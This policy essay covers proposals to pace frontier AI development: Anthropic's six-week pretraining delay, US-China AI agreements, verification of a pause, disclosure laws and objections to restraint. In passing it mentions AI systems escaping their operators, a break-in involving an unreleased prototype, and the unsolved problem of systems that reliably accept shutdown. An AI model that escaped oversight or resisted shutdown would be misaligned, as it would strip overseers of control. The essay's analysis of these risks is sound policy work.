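In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-part plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of that time. Current models do show such behaviour, and he argues that an extra year or two to study it could greatly reduce the risk. He notes that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

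Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". If the companies face a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary accord gives each of them little reason to comply when it could gain by defecting. The accord might do more in an assurance game, but only if rivals can see and trust the audits.

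In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run because its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights better. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

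The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure for the effect on safety. According to Lifland, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is presumably small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the run can start in January with better methods and make up most of the lost time. Lifland expects the company's 14-day wait to help more, if the company keeps to it as progress accelerates.

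The two estimates measure different things. Six weeks may be plenty of time to improve the security of the weights, and if Anthropic does so, the delay will have been worthwhile. But the delay gave the rest of the world almost no extra time. A wider agreement would also gain little time if it stopped only large training runs and let the research behind them continue.

The essay that announced the delay also calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. The essay is hard to reconcile with the company's position in June, when it wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The two are consistent if Anthropic would accept a verified pause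 but doesn't expect one. Even so, rivals now have less reason to be confident that Anthropic would hold back.

### Talks between the United States and China

China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

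Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but not exactly what the word means. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary announced a further agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

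None of these agreements is known to limit the training of new models or the use of AI to build them. A rule about military decisions applies to the use of finished systems, so a country could follow it while automating all of its AI research. The incident channel is more relevant, because if one side promptly told the other that a system had escaped its operators, both would learn something about the danger and might come to trust each other's reports a little more.

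The unsettled issues in the US-China talks include how to treat open-source models, China's access to US models, and how the talks relate to chip export controls, according to the think tank Brookings. The choice of delegates has also caused trouble. At a 2024 meeting in Geneva, the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

### What a pause would need

Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause needs terms covering what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Such a pause also needs a way for each party to check that the others have stopped.

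The trigger could be a capability, such as completing a month-long research project unaided, or a measure of automation, such as the share of research that AI does without close supervision. Companies currently measure both themselves, using tests that keep becoming too easy for new models. A trigger that requires conclusive evidence of an intelligence explosion would probably come too late, while one that goes off easily would halt work unnecessarily. Lifland prefers capping the computing power that companies devote to AI research to blocking models that reach some capability without matching improvements in safety. One advantage of a cap is that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety argument.

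Compliance is harder to verify for AI than for missiles. A missile silo has one purpose and a fixed location, but a data centre can use the same chips and electricity to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Anthropic considers violations much harder to detect in AI than in other technologies, and detecting a violation is easier than verifying that nobody has committed one. It also says the incentive to cheat is enormous, because a developer that continues in secret could take the lead.

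The largest training runs would be hard to hide because they need so many chips for months. But the amount of hardware a secret project needs keeps falling. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run that takes 90,000 chips now will take about 10,000 in two years. Inspectors looking for new training runs might also miss a company that kept improving a model it had already trained.

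Faster research would also leave inspectors less time to catch cheating. At ten times today's pace, a month of undetected cheating would produce ten months of progress, about as much as the US lead over China, so annual inspections would be nearly useless.

Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in companies that agree to have them, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators who work in the building every day could notice when staff move to a project nobody mentions, which an inspector reading reports would miss. But they can't find a secret laboratory run by someone else, so an international agreement would also need checks on chips and data centres. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare the tools for these checks now.

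Someone would also have to decide when the pause is over. A fixed date is easy to check but may arrive before anyone has solved the problem. A condition such as "when researchers know how to align superintelligence" fits the purpose better, but experts may never agree that it has been met. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter also promised to fight against a pause that never ends. A pause that lapses after a set period unless the parties renew it would partly avoid both problems, but a party that expected to win the race could refuse to renew it.

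Within a country, a regulator and the courts can settle disputes over AI controls. Amodei, as quoted by Lifland, wants a clear administrative process so that officials don't block models through arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that governments should have the power to block models but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable at present. Two great powers have no higher authority above them, so each would have to judge the other's conduct and decide whether to resume work. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as evidence that rivals can build a verification system. It adds that such systems took decades to develop and that there won't be that much time to develop one for AI.

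### What the laws require

The laws already in place ask much less than this. They rely mainly on disclosure.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed later that year, requires large developers to have written safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks, including loss of control, and to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the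 market.

Chan and colleagues conclude that current rules either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for AI research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. SB 53 applies to internal use, but it doesn't require a company to report how much of its research is done by unsupervised AI systems, or how quickly that share is rising. Reporting requirements tied to a model's release leave a larger gap. A company could use a new model for months to build its successor before it had to file such a report, and it would never have to file one if it didn't release the model. The prototype in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased model.

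Amodei now proposes that federal law should cover internal use as well as release, with compulsory risk assessments and testing. Lotz reports his view that such a law should mostly set minimum standards that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every safety rule (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Both men doubt that liability alone is enough. The threat of a lawsuit works best when the company could pay for the harm and a court could still hear the case, which would not be true in the worst cases.

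### The case against restraint

The most common objection to restraint is that it gives an advantage to whoever ignores it. Anthropic takes this objection seriously, and many US officials and companies fear that China would gain that advantage.

This may not be decisive, because a US slowdown could slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker US models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If each year of American delay also delays Chinese developers by six months, the United States would lose six months of its lead instead of 12. Six months could still be the whole lead, at the lower end of Amodei's range, and nobody has measured how strong the effect is.

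How much this matters depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei hopes to achieve a lot with an extra year or two, and the American lead might be just long enough to allow that. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, which would require China's agreement. His group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but no faster than it had to. Nobody has yet worked out even how to build a system that reliably accepts shutdown, so Lifland's estimate looks more realistic. But his plan is also riskier, because the United States would pause before there was any agreement to verify.

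Delay also means losing some of AI's benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, each year of delay could lead to many deaths, even though nobody could identify the victims. A pause in frontier development would still leave existing models available, and Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities never advanced beyond those of June 2026. A delay of a few weeks or months would do comparatively little harm, but a pause of decades would need much stronger evidence of danger.

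A sudden halt could also cause financial losses for many people who have never worked in the AI industry, because roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. This helps explain why a government might hesitate to order a halt even after an agreed trigger had been met, though it doesn't settle whether a halt would be right.

The hardest objection concerns who would hold the power to restrain AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Even fair rules might protect the current leaders, because a limit on new training would leave them with the best models and make it harder for others to catch up. An international body that controlled the world's AI chips would have more power over the technology than any company has today.

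Leaving AI development unrestrained could also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues write that checks on power work only while no party can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A state with a small lead in automated research might turn it into a decisive military advantage, and a rival that expected this might attack first. Within a state, rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. If AI systems did that work, rulers would need the cooperation of fewer people.

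Human control protects most people poorly if only a few humans have it. A chief executive or president who fully controlled a superintelligent system would have kept AI under control in the sense this debate usually intends, but could still take control away from everyone else. Any authority that can halt a company's research would also need limits, such as published criteria that apply to every developer, appeals to an independent court, and powers that expire unless a legislature renews them.
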